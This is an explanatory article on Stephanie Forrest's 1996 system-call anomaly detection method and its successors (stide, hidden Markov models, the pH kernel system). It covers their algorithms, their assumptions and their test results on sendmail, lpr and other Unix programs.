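# Stephanie Forrest's "A Sense of Self for Unix Processes" and system-call anomaly detection

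## System calls and the 1996 method for learning normal behavior

System-call anomaly detection is a computer security technique for detecting break-ins. A monitor records which requests a program makes to the operating system, and in what order, while the program is working properly. It then flags later runs in which requests follow one another in ways not in the record. The technique goes back to Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), who in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* tried it on the Unix mail program sendmail and, more briefly, on the printing program lpr. It is a form of host-based intrusion detection, meaning that it uses activity on the machine itself rather than network traffic.

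### Processes, system calls and privilege

A process is a running copy of a program. On Unix-like systems, each process has its own area of memory but cannot reach the disk or the network directly, because only one program, the kernel, has full access to the hardware. When a web browser needs to read its bookmarks file, it executes an instruction that switches the processor into a special mode and passes control to the kernel. The kernel checks that the process may read the file, fetches the data and returns control. Such a request is a system call, which the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The calls open, read and close act on files as their names suggest, mmap maps a file or other data into memory, and fork starts a copy of the current process. A process's trace is the ordered list of calls it makes.

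A process can affect things outside its own memory only through system calls. An attacker who takes over a process therefore needs them too, and what the attacker can do depends on the process's rights. Programs that deliver mail or accept logins need resources that ordinary users may not access, so Unix lets them run with the rights of root, the superuser, who can do anything on the machine. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) point out in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* that this arrangement is coarse, because a program that needs one protected resource gets permission to use all of them and has to be trusted to leave the rest alone. A running program with these extra rights is called a privileged process, and a programming error in it can give those rights to an ordinary user.

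Ko (1996), in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in a Distributed System*, gives the example of rdist, a utility that keeps copies of files identical across several machines and runs as root. To update a file, its server half creates a temporary file, writes the new contents, closes it, sets its owner (chown), sets its permissions (chmod) and renames it over the old copy. But chmod follows symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files. An attacker who replaces the temporary file with a link just before the chmod can make rdist change the permissions of any file on the system. Attackers used this to make an ordinary command shell give root's powers to anyone who started it.

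Intrusion detection in the mid-1990s had two branches. Misuse detection compares activity with stored patterns of known attacks. It reliably detects attacks whose patterns are stored, but as Ko observes, it is hard to write a pattern that covers every variant of an attack, and a new attack has no pattern. Anomaly detection learns a record of normal behavior and flags departures from it, so it can flag attacks that have not been seen before. Its drawback is that it can produce false positives, where it flags legitimate behavior, and false negatives, where it misses an attack.

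Most anomaly detectors of the time monitored users, recording when and from where they logged in, how much processor time they used and which files they opened. One detector, TIM, derived rules from past events, for instance that after three particular events in a row a fourth follows 95% of the time. But users' habits change, and it is hard to say how much change should raise an alarm. Ko adds that an experienced attacker can change his behavior slowly enough to avoid one. Monitoring users also produced a lot of data; Hofmeyr and colleagues cite a figure of 3 to 35 megabytes of audit records per user per day.

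### Self and other

Three of the 1996 paper's four authors worked in the computer science department of the University of New Mexico. Stephanie Forrest had earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1985 and worked on genetic algorithms and computer models of the immune system. Steven Hofmeyr and Anil Somayaji were doctoral students. Hofmeyr later applied the immune analogy to computer networks in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security* (1999). Thomas Longstaff came from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which had published warnings about several of the security holes the group later tested.

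They took the immune system as their starting point. Immunologists traditionally describe its task as telling "self", the body's own cells and molecules, from "other", such as bacteria and viruses. It does this without a complete list of diseases, an ability one would also want in a detector of unknown attacks. Forrest had already tried the idea on files in 1994, in a paper written with the immunologist Alan Perelson and others. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer system. The 1994 program cut the protected data into short strings, generated random strings of the same length, discarded those that matched the data and kept the rest as detectors. If a detector later matched something, the data had changed. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997), in *Computer Immunology*, mention one case in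 which as few as ten detectors protected 655 strings with essentially complete reliability.

Self is easy to define for a file that should never change. It is harder to define for a working computer, because users legitimately edit files, install software and change their habits. The group needed a definition that would allow these changes but still reveal an attack. The immune system inspects peptides, short protein fragments that occur in all living matter and generally differ between self and other. Forrest and colleagues chose short sequences of system calls as the computer's equivalent of peptides. They acknowledge that this choice limits which attacks can be detected. Just as an immune system that inspects proteins cannot protect the body against radiation, a monitor that inspects the order of calls should miss an attack that doesn't change the order. They also note that confidentiality,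 a large part of computer security, has no counterpart in the immune system.

The analogy with the immune system clearly shaped what Forrest and her colleagues looked for, which was something small and present in every program. It is also why they wanted each site to have its own record of normal behavior, so that an attack missed on one machine might still be caught on another. But the 1996 method stores the normal patterns themselves instead of using the random detectors of 1994, and a reader can follow it without knowing any immunology. By 1998 Hofmeyr and colleagues were saying that they largely ignored the connection so that they could concentrate on the concrete mechanism.

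Forrest and colleagues chose to monitor running programs because code on a disk does no damage until it runs, and then it does damage through system calls. Among running programs, they picked the privileged ones, which are the most dangerous if compromised and also the most predictable. A mail server, for example, has a narrow job and does it in much the same way from month to month. Many privileged programs also accept connections from outside, which makes them a natural place to watch for intrusions. Forrest and colleagues concede that this choice leaves out an intruder who logs in with somebody else's password, since no privileged program need misbehave in that case.

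### Specifications written by hand

Calvin Ko, George Fink and Karl Levitt of the University of California, Davis, had already proposed monitoring privileged programs in *Automated detection of vulnerabilities in privileged programs by execution monitoring* (1994). Their approach was to write down what each program is supposed to do and report any behavior outside that description that endangers security. The descriptions, called program policies, combined simple predicate logic with regular expressions (a compact notation for patterns in a sequence), and a monitor compared them with the machine's audit records. Ko's thesis later replaced this notation with a type of grammar, so that a program's behavior could be checked by parsing it, much as a compiler parses source code.

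An advantage of specifications is that they can be written without knowing a program's vulnerabilities. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko 1995) bases each specification on the program's function and the site's security policy, and its prototype monitor detected several known attacks as they happened. The 1994 paper describes the specifications as surprisingly concise. They can also name particular files and users, because they cover a call's parameters as well as its type.

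Forrest's group adopted the focus on privileged processes from earlier work. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji acknowledge in their 2008 retrospective, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, that the focus on system calls came from it too. Instead of relying on a written policy, their monitor builds its description of a program from examples of normal runs and treats the program as a black box. Hofmeyr and colleagues defend this by arguing that writing a policy requires specialized knowledge of the program, and that the policy's author can make the same kinds of mistakes as the programmer.

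Their more interesting argument is that legal behavior is not always normal. A program that runs out of disk space may execute error-handling code that its author wrote on purpose. This behavior is legal but not normal, and an administrator would want to know about it. A specification could easily permit it, but a record of ordinary runs will probably not contain it, or a rarely used feature that an attacker has learned to exploit. However, an innocent user may be the first to try that feature, and a specification that allows it will not raise a false alarm.

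### The lookahead-pair algorithm

The method has a learning stage and a checking stage. In the learning stage, someone runs the program as it is normally used while a tracing tool records the system calls of each process. If a process forks, the tool traces the new process separately, and the monitor learns from that trace too. The 1996 tool could not follow virtual forks, a variant of fork, so the traces omit them.

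The monitor then slides a window of k + 1 consecutive calls along each trace, one call at a time, where k is a small fixed number called the lookahead. At each position, it stores which call comes 1, 2, and so on up to k places after the window's first call. Each stored item, called a lookahead pair, consists of two calls and the distance between them. The collected pairs form the program's profile, or normal database. Each program has its own profile, which holds only for one version, configuration and pattern of use.

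Forrest and colleagues illustrate this with a lookahead of 3 and a normal trace of eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call getrlimit looks up a limit on the resources a process may use.) The complete profile looks like this:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
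| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |
| close | – | – | – |

In the checking stage the monitor slides the same window along a new trace and looks up every pair. A pair that is missing from the profile is a mismatch. Suppose that the new trace differs from the old one in a single place, with open instead of mmap as the fourth call:

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

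This produces four mismatches:

- open with another open three places later
- read with open two places later
- open with another open directly after it
- open with getrlimit two places later

The fourth call belongs to six pairs, three with the calls before it and three with the calls after it. Two of the six match the profile, because other parts of the normal trace contain mmap with open directly after it, and open with mmap three places later. So a changed call does not always cause a mismatch in every pair it belongs to.

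To compare traces of different lengths, the authors divide the number of mismatches by the largest number possible. A trace of L calls contains L − 1 pairs at distance one, L − 2 at distance two, and so on down to L − k at distance k. The sum is

kL − k(k + 1)/2 = k(L − (k + 1)/2).

With L = 8 and k = 3, this gives 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, which equals 7 + 6 + 5. Four mismatches out of 18 is 22%.

That percentage is high only because the trace is so short. If the same four mismatches occurred in an otherwise normal trace of 1,000 calls, the maximum would be 2,994 and the rate about 0.13%. Most of the attacks Forrest and her colleagues studied were brief, which was one reason they wondered whether another measure would suit a monitor that runs continuously. The 1996 paper reports both the count and the percentage, and sets no threshold for calling behavior an attack.

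Storing pairs also makes the profile more permissive, because a sequence that never occurred in normal runs can still pass if each of its pairs did. Suppose the lookahead is 2 and normal runs have included "open, read, close", "open, mmap, write" and "stat, read, write" (stat looks up information about a file). The sequence "open, read, write" then passes even though it has never occurred, since each of its three pairs has. This reduces false positives when the learning stage has missed some harmless combination, but it also makes it slightly easier for an attack to go undetected. By 1997 Forrest and colleagues had switched to whole sequences, which they found gave better results. The later system pH, which slows down misbehaving programs, went back to pairs, matching each call with the calls before it.

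The 1996 experiments used windows of 5, 6 and 11 calls. Unix had about 180 system calls at the time, so a window of six allows 180 × 180 × 5, or 162,000, different pairs. The method depends on a program's normal runs producing very few of these pairs, because if they produced most of them, hardly anything could count as a mismatch. Speed was less of a concern. The work grows in proportion to the length of the trace, and the 1996 program processed recorded traces at about 1,250 calls per second.

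The profile ignores the arguments of a call, so opening a harmless text file looks the same as opening the password file. It also ignores timing, the instructions the program executes between calls, and frequency, so a pair that occurred once in a million calls is as normal as one that occurs constantly. Forrest and colleagues knew that some attacks might be visible only in the information they discarded, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. In the retrospective, they recall that they first tested call sequences only as a base case and expected to need improvements before the method worked.

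### The two assumptions

Forrest and colleagues state that detection by this method depends on two assumptions: that the order of a program's system calls is locally consistent in normal operation, and that exploiting a security hole makes the program execute some unusual short sequence of calls.

A program's system calls should be locally consistent because its code mostly stays the same while it runs, and the calls sit at fixed places in that code. Branches and function calls change the large-scale order, so a complete run of a complicated program will probably never repeat exactly, but the few calls around any given point should vary much less. Anyone can test this by recording a program for a while and checking whether new pairs of calls stop appearing.

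The assumption about attacks is weaker. "A Sense of Self for Unix Processes" gives three reasons to expect attacks to look unusual. An attempted break-in may push the program into an error condition that normal runs never reach. An intruder who replaces part of the running program with other code will probably make calls in an order the original never used. And a successful intruder will very likely need to start a new process to do anything useful, which should be noticeable. These are reasonable expectations about break-ins of the period, but the last two depend on what the intruder chooses to do, and nothing in the method forces an intruder to make calls in an unusual order.

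Some attacks violate the assumption even when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection. Forrest and colleagues did not expect to catch race conditions, in which the attacker interferes with a file between two steps of a privileged program. In the rdist attack, for example, the attacker's own process swaps the file, and the privileged process then makes its usual calls in their usual order, with root's rights, on the wrong file. Ko's grammars can describe how several processes may interleave, and his thesis includes a policy for a race condition in the mail program binmail. A profile of call pairs from one process at a time cannot record how processes interleave, and Forrest and colleagues accepted that catching these attacks would require a different definition of self.

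## What the tests from 1996 to 2002 found

Forrest and colleagues first tested the two assumptions on sendmail, a large program with varied behavior. Several attacks on it were public. If the method worked on sendmail, they expected it to work for many other privileged programs. They ran the sendmail that came with SunOS, Sun's version of Unix, on unpatched machines.

### The first profile and the first attacks

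Real mail might not have exercised all of sendmail's features, so the group wrote 112 test messages to cover as many as possible. The messages ranged from one line to 300,000 bytes and contained plain text, compressed files or encrypted files. Some bounced, some waited in a queue and some went to accounts that forwarded them elsewhere.

Together the messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six the profile held only about 1,500 pairs, just under 1% of the 162,000 possible. Nearly all of these pairs appeared within the first 3,000 calls. Sendmail's calls were therefore locally consistent, at least for mail the experimenters wrote themselves.

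The profile was also specific to sendmail. The group checked seven other programs against it, and the share of mismatched pairs ranged from 4.8% for a web server to 32.1% for `ls -l`, which lists files in detail.

They then traced four successful attacks:

- **sunsendmailcp** uses a command-line option to make sendmail append a message to a system file, which can give a local user root's rights.
- **syslog** makes sendmail log an error message so long that it overflows its area of memory and overwrites part of the running program with the attacker's code. That code opens a root shell to whoever connects to a certain port.
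- **decode** exploits a mail address on older installations that passed messages to an unpacking program, which wrote files under whatever name the sender gave. A remote user could modify any file that all users may write to.
- **lprcp** exploits the fact that lpr had only 1,000 names for the files in its print queue and reused them without deleting the old files. The attacker queues a symbolic link to the victim's file, advances the counter by 1,000 jobs and prints a file that overwrites the victim's.

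The group also tried two attacks that failed because of Sun's patches, sm565a and sm5x, and one ordinary error, in which two accounts forward their mail to each other in a loop. These are the results for a window of six:

| Trace | Type | Mismatches | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunsendmailcp | attack | 95 | 4.1% |
| syslog (four runs) | attack | 137–470 | 1.5–4.2% |
| decode | attack | 24 | 0.3% |
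| lprcp | attack on lpr | 12 | 1.4% |
| sm565a | failed attack | 36 | 0.4% |
| sm5x | failed attack | 157 | 1.7% |
| forwarding loop | error | 58 | 1.8% |

(The running text of the 1996 paper gives 1.7 to 5.3% for syslog at this window, but those are the figures for a window of 11.)

Every attack produced mismatches, as the second assumption predicts. Forrest and her colleagues hoped that errors would deviate from normal less than attacks do, but the forwarding loop, an error, produced a higher percentage of mismatches than the decode and lprcp attacks. Any percentage threshold low enough to catch decode would also have flagged the loop.

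Forrest and her colleagues didn't set a threshold, arguing that with a nearly complete profile any mismatch is in principle significant. They also couldn't measure a false-positive rate, because whenever a normal test message produced a mismatch, they added the new pairs to the profile. Normal mail therefore ended up with zero mismatches by construction, and the 1996 results don't show how often a real mail server would have raised false alarms.

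### Whole sequences and a new score

By 1998 the group had changed both the profile and the measure of abnormality. Hofmeyr and colleagues stored every distinct sequence of ten consecutive calls from the normal traces, and a new sequence matched only if it was identical to a stored one. They also wanted a measure that a long trace would not dilute, because the anomalies they had seen came in short bursts.

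Their new score uses the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two sequences of equal length differ. For each sequence s in a new trace, the monitor finds the distance to the most similar normal sequence:

d_min(s) = the smallest d(s, n) over all normal sequences n.

The score of the trace is its largest d_min divided by the sequence length k. It ranges from 0, when every sequence is in the profile, to 1, when some sequence differs from all normal ones in every position.

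With k = 3, suppose the normal trace is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap. The profile then holds four sequences:

- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

If the sixth call of the trace is changed from read to mmap, two of its five sequences are new: "mmap, open, mmap" and "open, mmap, mmap". The first differs in one position from "mmap, open, read", and the second in one position from "read, mmap, mmap". Both have a d_min of 1, so the score is 1/3, or about 0.33.

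Hofmeyr and colleagues say they cannot justify this measure theoretically, and they judge it by its results. Oddly, if an attack garbles three calls in a row and leaves the calls around them intact, the score can be 1.0 with sequences of three calls and only 0.5 with sequences of six.

The profiles stayed small. Sendmail's held 1,318 sequences and took up 9,085 bytes. The profile for lpr held 198 sequences, and the one for ftpd, a file-transfer server, held 1,017. Sendmail used 53 different calls, which could form about 10¹⁷ sequences of length ten.

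Most of the successful attacks scored between 0.5 and 0.7. These included a new attack on ftpd, which a configuration mistake had allowed to run other programs with root privileges. Decode again produced the weakest signal, scoring as low as 0.2 in some runs. The two failed attacks scored 0.6. The forwarding loop scored 0.4 to 0.6, so the new measure did not separate errors from attacks either.

The researchers still expected the method to miss race conditions and intruders using stolen accounts, and they added to this list users who break a site's rules without involving a privileged program. However, the method can detect some attacks that depend on a symbolic link. It detected both lprcp and an attack on swinstall, a program on Hewlett-Packard's version of Unix.

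### Printing at two sites

The group needed data from ordinary use to learn how often the method raises false alarms. They traced lpr at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where 77 machines printed 2,766 jobs in two weeks, and on one machine at the University of New Mexico (UNM), which printed 1,234 jobs in 13 weeks.

Hofmeyr and colleagues worried more about false positives than about missed attacks. They argued that if a system has n independent layers of defense and each misses an attack with probability p, all of them miss it with probability pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as layers are added. But if each layer raises a false alarm with probability q, the expected number of false alarms is nq, which grows with n.

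The researchers set the threshold at the highest value of d_min that still detected the lprcp attack. They then built a profile from up to 700 randomly chosen MIT jobs, tested it on the remaining 2,066 and repeated this 100 times. This produced about one false positive per 100 jobs, or two a day at MIT's rate of printing. With 1,400 jobs in the profile, the rate fell by about half.

A real monitor would learn from whichever jobs came first. When Hofmeyr and colleagues built the profile from the first 700 jobs, the other 2,066 produced only six false positives. Three came from a machine that lacked the file lpr uses to contact the printing service, so those jobs probably never printed. The other three came from users printing through symbolic links. The group argues that an administrator would want to know about the missing file, which would leave three false alarms.

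These results are good, but they come from one program and one attack. The threshold was set using lprcp alone. Detecting a less anomalous attack on lpr would have required a lower threshold, which more legitimate jobs would have crossed. Hofmeyr and colleagues call the results tentative for this reason.

The two sites also allowed a first check of the group's diversity conjecture, that an attack missed on one machine might be caught on another. The sites' profiles differed. With sequences of length ten, MIT's profile held 876 sequences and UNM's held 569. At a shorter length, the two profiles shared only 141 sequences, 29% of MIT's profile and 40% of UNM's. Some of the difference may reflect the very different numbers of machines and jobs at the two sites.

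But these differences barely affected detection. The lprcp attack produced 17 distinct unfamiliar sequences against MIT's profile and 16 against UNM's, and all 16 were among the 17. Hofmeyr and colleagues concluded that an attack might leave a recognizable signature that sites could share. The result is discouraging for the diversity conjecture, though, because dissimilar profiles don't help defenders if an attack looks the same against both.

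### Four models of the same data

A more sophisticated model might make better use of the same calls. The group tested this in 1999, when Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, compared four methods:

- **Stide** (sequence time-delay embedding) stores whole sequences, as in 1998, but replaces the Hamming score with a count of how many of the last 20 sequences were mismatches. They called this the locality frame count, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold.
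- **T-stide** also treats rare sequences as mismatches, namely those that make up less than 0.001% of the training data.
- **RIPPER**, a rule-learning program, derives rules that predict the last call of a sequence from the calls before it. Breaking a rule that almost always held in training counts as a mismatch.
- **A hidden Markov model** represents the program as a set of unobserved states. Each state has a probability of producing each system call and of moving to each other state. A call is a mismatch if only very improbable steps could have produced it.

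The data were much broader than before. They included live traces of lpr (from both universities), named (an internet name server) and xlock (a screen-locking program), as well as 44.5 million calls from a working mail server. The attacks included memory overflows, denial-of-service attacks and Trojan versions of login and ps that contained a hidden back door. Some of the Trojan traces came from ordinary users who never used the back door, which made the test strict because the foreign code did not run.

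Warrender and colleagues chose comparable amounts of training data for such different programs by adding traces until new sequences appeared less than once in every ten traces. They counted an attack as detected if any alarm sounded during it, and measured false positives as the share of individual decisions that wrongly flagged normal behavior. A typical trace is very roughly a thousand calls long, so a rate of 0.001 would mean about one false alarm per trace. A usable monitor needs a far lower rate.

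At thresholds chosen for high detection, stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov model each detected 96.9% of attacks on average, missing two of the login traces. RIPPER missed three and reached 95.3%. False-positive rates differed by orders of magnitude between programs and were highest for sendmail and UNM's lpr. They differed much less between methods, except that t-stide did consistently worse than the rest. This is because one long xlock trace repeats the same five calls so often that any other normal sequence looks rare by comparison.

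The hidden Markov model was the most accurate on average, but training it on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for each of the other methods. Warrender and colleagues conclude that "weaker methods than HMMs are likely sufficient" and that the choice of what to monitor matters more than the choice of model. They did not measure statistical significance, and they warn that one more data set might have changed the ranking. Even without an exact ranking, a method that trains in hours and performs about as well is the obvious choice.

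### Why a window of six?

In 1998 the group tried sequence lengths from 2 to 30. Length made little difference once it reached six, but the decode attack went undetected at anything shorter. The group chose ten to leave a margin. Other researchers adopted six without knowing why it worked.

Tan and Maxion (2002) found in *Why 6?* that stide can detect a minimal foreign sequence only if its window is at least as long as the sequence. A minimal foreign sequence is one that never occurs in the normal traces, although every shorter sequence inside it does.

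A toy trace shows why. Suppose the program's normal trace is

open, read, write, stat, read, write, close

and an attack produces

open, read, write, close.

With a window of two, the monitor checks "open, read", "read, write" and "write, close". With a window of three, it checks "open, read, write" and "read, write, close". All of these sequences are in the normal trace. The monitor needs a window of four to check "open, read, write, close", which the program has never done before. Adjusting the alarm threshold can't help a monitor with a shorter window, because it has no mismatches to count.

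Tan and Maxion confirmed this with artificial data. They generated a training stream of a million symbols, inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into test streams, and tried windows from 2 to 15. Stide detected the inserted sequence if and only if the window was at least as long as the sequence. They also tested a simpler relative of the hidden Markov model that estimates the probability of each symbol given the ones before it. This model detected every sequence at every window length because it could respond to the rare pieces that made up each one, while stide treats a rare piece as normal.

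They then searched the UNM attack traces. One of the decode traces contained no minimal foreign sequence shorter than six calls, and only one of exactly six, "fork, connect, close, close, connect, open". Every other attack trace contained a shorter one. The number six therefore came from a single trace, without which a smaller window would have detected every attack in the data. Another group had found that a window of two was enough for the attacks it studied. Nobody can find the right length by studying normal behavior, because the length depends on which foreign sequences future attacks will produce.

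Tan and Maxion point out that nobody had shown whether the unfamiliar sequences in the attack traces came from the attacks. The one in the decode trace might have been normal behavior that the training messages did not produce.

The figures for lprcp support their worry. The attack consists of 1,001 print jobs of about 164 calls each, and it produced 11,009 mismatches against UNM's profile, an average of eleven per job. Only the final job overwrites the victim's file, and it is too short to account for all the mismatches. Many must have come from earlier jobs, whose only role in the attack was to advance a counter. The monitor detected the script, but perhaps mostly because the script printed in a way that UNM's users did not.

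### Pairs against whole sequences

Tan and Maxion thought that an overlong window would cost computing time but not accuracy. Later measurements of false positives contradict this, and they also cast doubt on the group's decision to abandon pairs. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, ran both methods on the UNM data. For the name server they used 21 days of traces for training and 12 for testing, with these results:

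| Window | False positives per day, pairs | False positives per day, whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 9.07 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 34.24 |
| 32 | 7.11 | 1,534 |

With a window of six, pairs produced one false alarm every four days, compared with nine a day for the other method. Pairs also did much better on xlock, but only modestly better on lpr.

Pairs produced fewer false alarms because they are more permissive. At a window of six, the name server's profile accepted 958 sequences when built from whole sequences and about 9.4 million when built from pairs. This should also make attacks easier to miss. Inoue and Somayaji did not compare the two methods' detection rates. They relied on the earlier UNM experiments, in which both methods had caught similar attacks at windows of six to ten. Somayaji also had a stake in the result because he had chosen pairs for pH. Still,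 a thirty-five-to-one difference in false alarms is hard to dismiss, and most later researchers had tested only whole sequences.

Inoue and Somayaji also tried to get the benefit of a long window with fewer false positives by comparing only a few randomly chosen positions within it. With six positions in a window of 32, false positives on the name server averaged about two a day for pairs and 4.4 for sequences, compared with 7.11 and 1,534 when they compared every position. They were puzzled that, for sequences, this method produced fewer false positives than an ordinary window of six, and they left the explanation to further research.

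## pH, which slows down programs that behave abnormally

Until 1999 the group's monitors only raised alarms, which somebody had to read. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) wanted the computer to stop an attack by itself, which makes a false positive much more harmful. At the false-alarm rate of the 1998 printing test, a monitor that killed every process it flagged would have killed two legitimate jobs a day at MIT's laboratory. Commercial products could already kill processes, cut connections and block whole networks, but Somayaji and Forrest thought the risk of a wrong response was too high for these measures to become widely used.

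They didn't expect better detectors to solve this, because legitimate users keep doing things that no monitor has recorded before, and administrators keep installing software and adding accounts. Some actions are also ambiguous. Changing a system configuration file is routine for an administrator but a security violation for an outsider.

The researchers looked for a response that does little harm when it is wrong. Their model was homeostasis, the way living things keep their internal state steady through many small corrections. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, gives the example of body temperature, where people shiver harder the colder they are. The researchers' system, pH (for "process homeostasis"), corrects a program by delaying its system calls. Users barely notice a short delay, but a long one causes network connections and other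 programs to time out, which in practice ends the process. Unix already used delays at login to hinder password guessing.

In their 2008 retrospective, Forrest and colleagues call this principle graduated response. They contrast it with firewalls and access controls, which either allow something or block it.

### One system call through the modified kernel

Somayaji had tried other ways of observing system calls. The tracing tool that collected most of the group's earlier data slowed programs down by 50% or more and often crashed sendmail. A modified system library was fast, but code that an attacker injects through a memory overflow typically bypasses the library and calls the kernel directly. He therefore built pH into the Linux kernel, where it could observe every call and delay any of them.

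pH keeps two tables of lookahead pairs for each program. The training array collects every pair the program produces. The testing array is the working profile, and pH changes it only by replacing it with a copy of the training array. All processes running the same program share these tables, but each process has its own record of recent anomalies.

When a process makes a system call, the following happens:

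1. pH adds the call to the process's window of recent calls (six in the 2000 version) and stores any new pairs in the training array.
2. It looks up the window's pairs in the testing array, if the program has one yet. A single missing pair makes the call anomalous.
3. It notes the result in a list covering the process's last 128 calls. The number of anomalous calls in this list is the locality frame count.
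4. If the count is above zero, pH puts the process to sleep while other processes run.
5. The kernel carries out the call.

The length of the sleep is

delay = 2^(locality frame count) × delay factor × 1/100 second.

In the 2000 tests the delay factor was 4, which gives these delays:

| Anomalous calls among the last 128 | Delay for each call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds |
| 12 | about 164 seconds |
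| 20 | about 11.7 hours |

The delay applies to normal calls too, as long as an anomaly remains among the last 128. One isolated anomaly delays a process by about ten seconds in total, spread over 128 calls. Each further anomaly among those calls doubles the delay, so a cluster of 20 effectively stops the process, while 20 scattered over a long run slow it very little. Warrender and colleagues had counted anomalies over only 20 sequences, but Somayaji chose 128 after finding that the anomalies from one attack could lie 35 calls apart. He later lowered the delay factor to 1 because he found that higher values mostly made false positives more troublesome.

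### Learning new behavior and refusing to start programs

If pH starts using a profile too early, it delays legitimate behavior that it has not yet recorded, but the program is unprotected until the profile is in use. pH therefore waits until new pairs have become rare. Let T be the number of calls recorded since training began, and N the number recorded up to the last new pair. pH accepts the profile when T/N exceeds a set ratio. If a program has made 25 calls and its last new pair came at the sixth, T/N is 25/6, or about 4.2, which exceeds a set ratio of 4. The 2000 version also set minimum values for N and for the number of calls since the last new pair. The 2002 version instead requires a further week without a new pair. An administrator can also put a profile into use manually.

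Normal behavior changes after that, so pH needs a way to accept the change. It keeps a running total of each program's anomalies, however far apart they are. In the 2000 version, when the total passes a limit, pH copies the training array over the testing array and treats the new behavior as normal from then on. Somayaji and Forrest call this "tolerization", a term from immunology. They recommend a limit below 10 on a newly installed system and at least 20 once it has settled down. The more cautious 2002 version withdraws the working profile and returns the program to training until the profile is stable again. Users can also trigger this with a command when they think pH is wrongly delaying a program.

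Tolerization could also cause pH to treat an attack as normal, and a second limit is meant to prevent this. If the locality frame count exceeds 12, pH erases the training array so that the suspicious pairs cannot enter the working profile.

In Somayaji's example, the limit on the running total of anomalies is 30, and a program produces 20 anomalies in every run but never more than 10 in any 128 consecutive calls. The total passes 30 during the second run, and pH stops delaying the program. If the 20 anomalies come close together instead, pH erases the training data, resets the total to zero and keeps slowing down every later run until a user intervenes.

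pH handles the execve system call separately because a process uses it to replace the program it is running with another, and pH then loads the new program's profile. An attacker who has taken over a mail server could therefore make one anomalous call, the execve that starts a command shell. From then on, pH would compare the shell's calls with the shell's own profile, where they look normal. To prevent this, pH records the highest locality frame count a process has reached and blocks the execve if that count reaches a threshold. The 2000 version made the call fail, which could change what a legitimate program did next. The 2002 version suspends the call for two days, which gives someone time to release or kill the process.

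### Which response stopped which attack

Somayaji and Forrest tested pH on three attacks that give the attacker root privileges. Two targeted the server for SSH, a remote login program. One used a back door with a built-in password, and the other used a buffer overflow. The delays slowed both attackers but still let them in, while refusing execve stopped both. The third attack used sendmail to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel. Refusing execve had no effect on it, because sendmail didn't start a shell but created a file that would later run as a root shell. The delays, which lasted at least two hours, stopped this attack.

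By 2002 Somayaji had results for nine attacks, two of them worked out from older recorded traces. Although pH is known for its delays, delays alone were enough against only two of the nine attacks. Suspending execve, which is close to an all-or-nothing response, was enough against six. In several cases the delays had little chance to work. For example, a back door that Somayaji added to su, the program for switching to another user's account, produced just one anomaly, the execve itself. With a delay factor of 1, this slowed the intruder by 2.56 seconds in total.

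Neither response would have stopped the ninth attack, lprcp. Each of its print jobs produces only a few anomalies, and lpr does not call execve during the attack. By about the fifteenth job, the running total of anomalies would have passed 30, and pH would have stopped delaying lpr.

### Overhead and daily use

Somayaji and Forrest measured how much monitoring every process slowed a 266 MHz Pentium II, with pH's delays switched off. pH added about 4.7 microseconds to simple calls that normally took between one and three. Starting a small program through a shell took almost twice as long. But most programs spend only a fraction of their time on system calls, so the overall effect was much smaller. Compiling the Linux kernel took 4% longer, and a search through the whole file system, which does little except make system calls, took almost 10% longer. The frame rate of the video game Quake 2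 didn't change noticeably. The 2002 version reduced the time added to a simple call to 1.9 microseconds, an overhead low enough for everyday use.

False alarms caused more trouble. When Somayaji and Forrest ran pH on their own computers, the profiles of privileged programs such as login, sendmail and cron (which runs scheduled jobs) stabilized after a day or two. The profiles of large programs such as the web browser Netscape and the text editor Emacs never did, so pH neither delayed nor protected those programs.

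Small desktop programs had the opposite problem of getting working profiles too soon. A clock or battery meter repeats the same few calls, so it soon had a profile, but its behavior then changed when the user moved a window. The X server, which controls the screen for all graphical programs, was the worst case. Delaying it could freeze the user's session, or leave the video hardware in an inconsistent state if the server was starting or shutting down. Starting and stopping the server a few times during training avoided most of these failures. They occurred because the 2000 rule counted calls and ignored time, so a busy program could appear to have settled before it had shown much of its behavior. Somayaji therefore added the one-week wait.

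### False positives on four machines

For his dissertation, Somayaji recorded how the revised system behaved on four working computers. He wanted to know how often pH would bother people, so he mainly counted the times somebody told it to stop delaying a program. He left out the first days of each trial, when no profile could have been in use yet.

| Machine | Days counted | Anomalies per day | Interventions per day | Programs with a working profile at the end |
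|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somayaji's home computer | 20.0 | 53.1 | 2.45 | 161 of 528 |
| One person's workstation at UNM | 17.8 | 31.3 | 0.45 | 72 of 279 |
| UNM department mail and web server | 65.7 | 21.8 | 0.61 | 105 of 823 |
| School web server in Nashville | 74.7 | 6.3 | 0.20 | 62 of 213 |

(An administrator made 16 of the 40 interventions on the department server by mistake. Without them the rate is 0.37 a day.)

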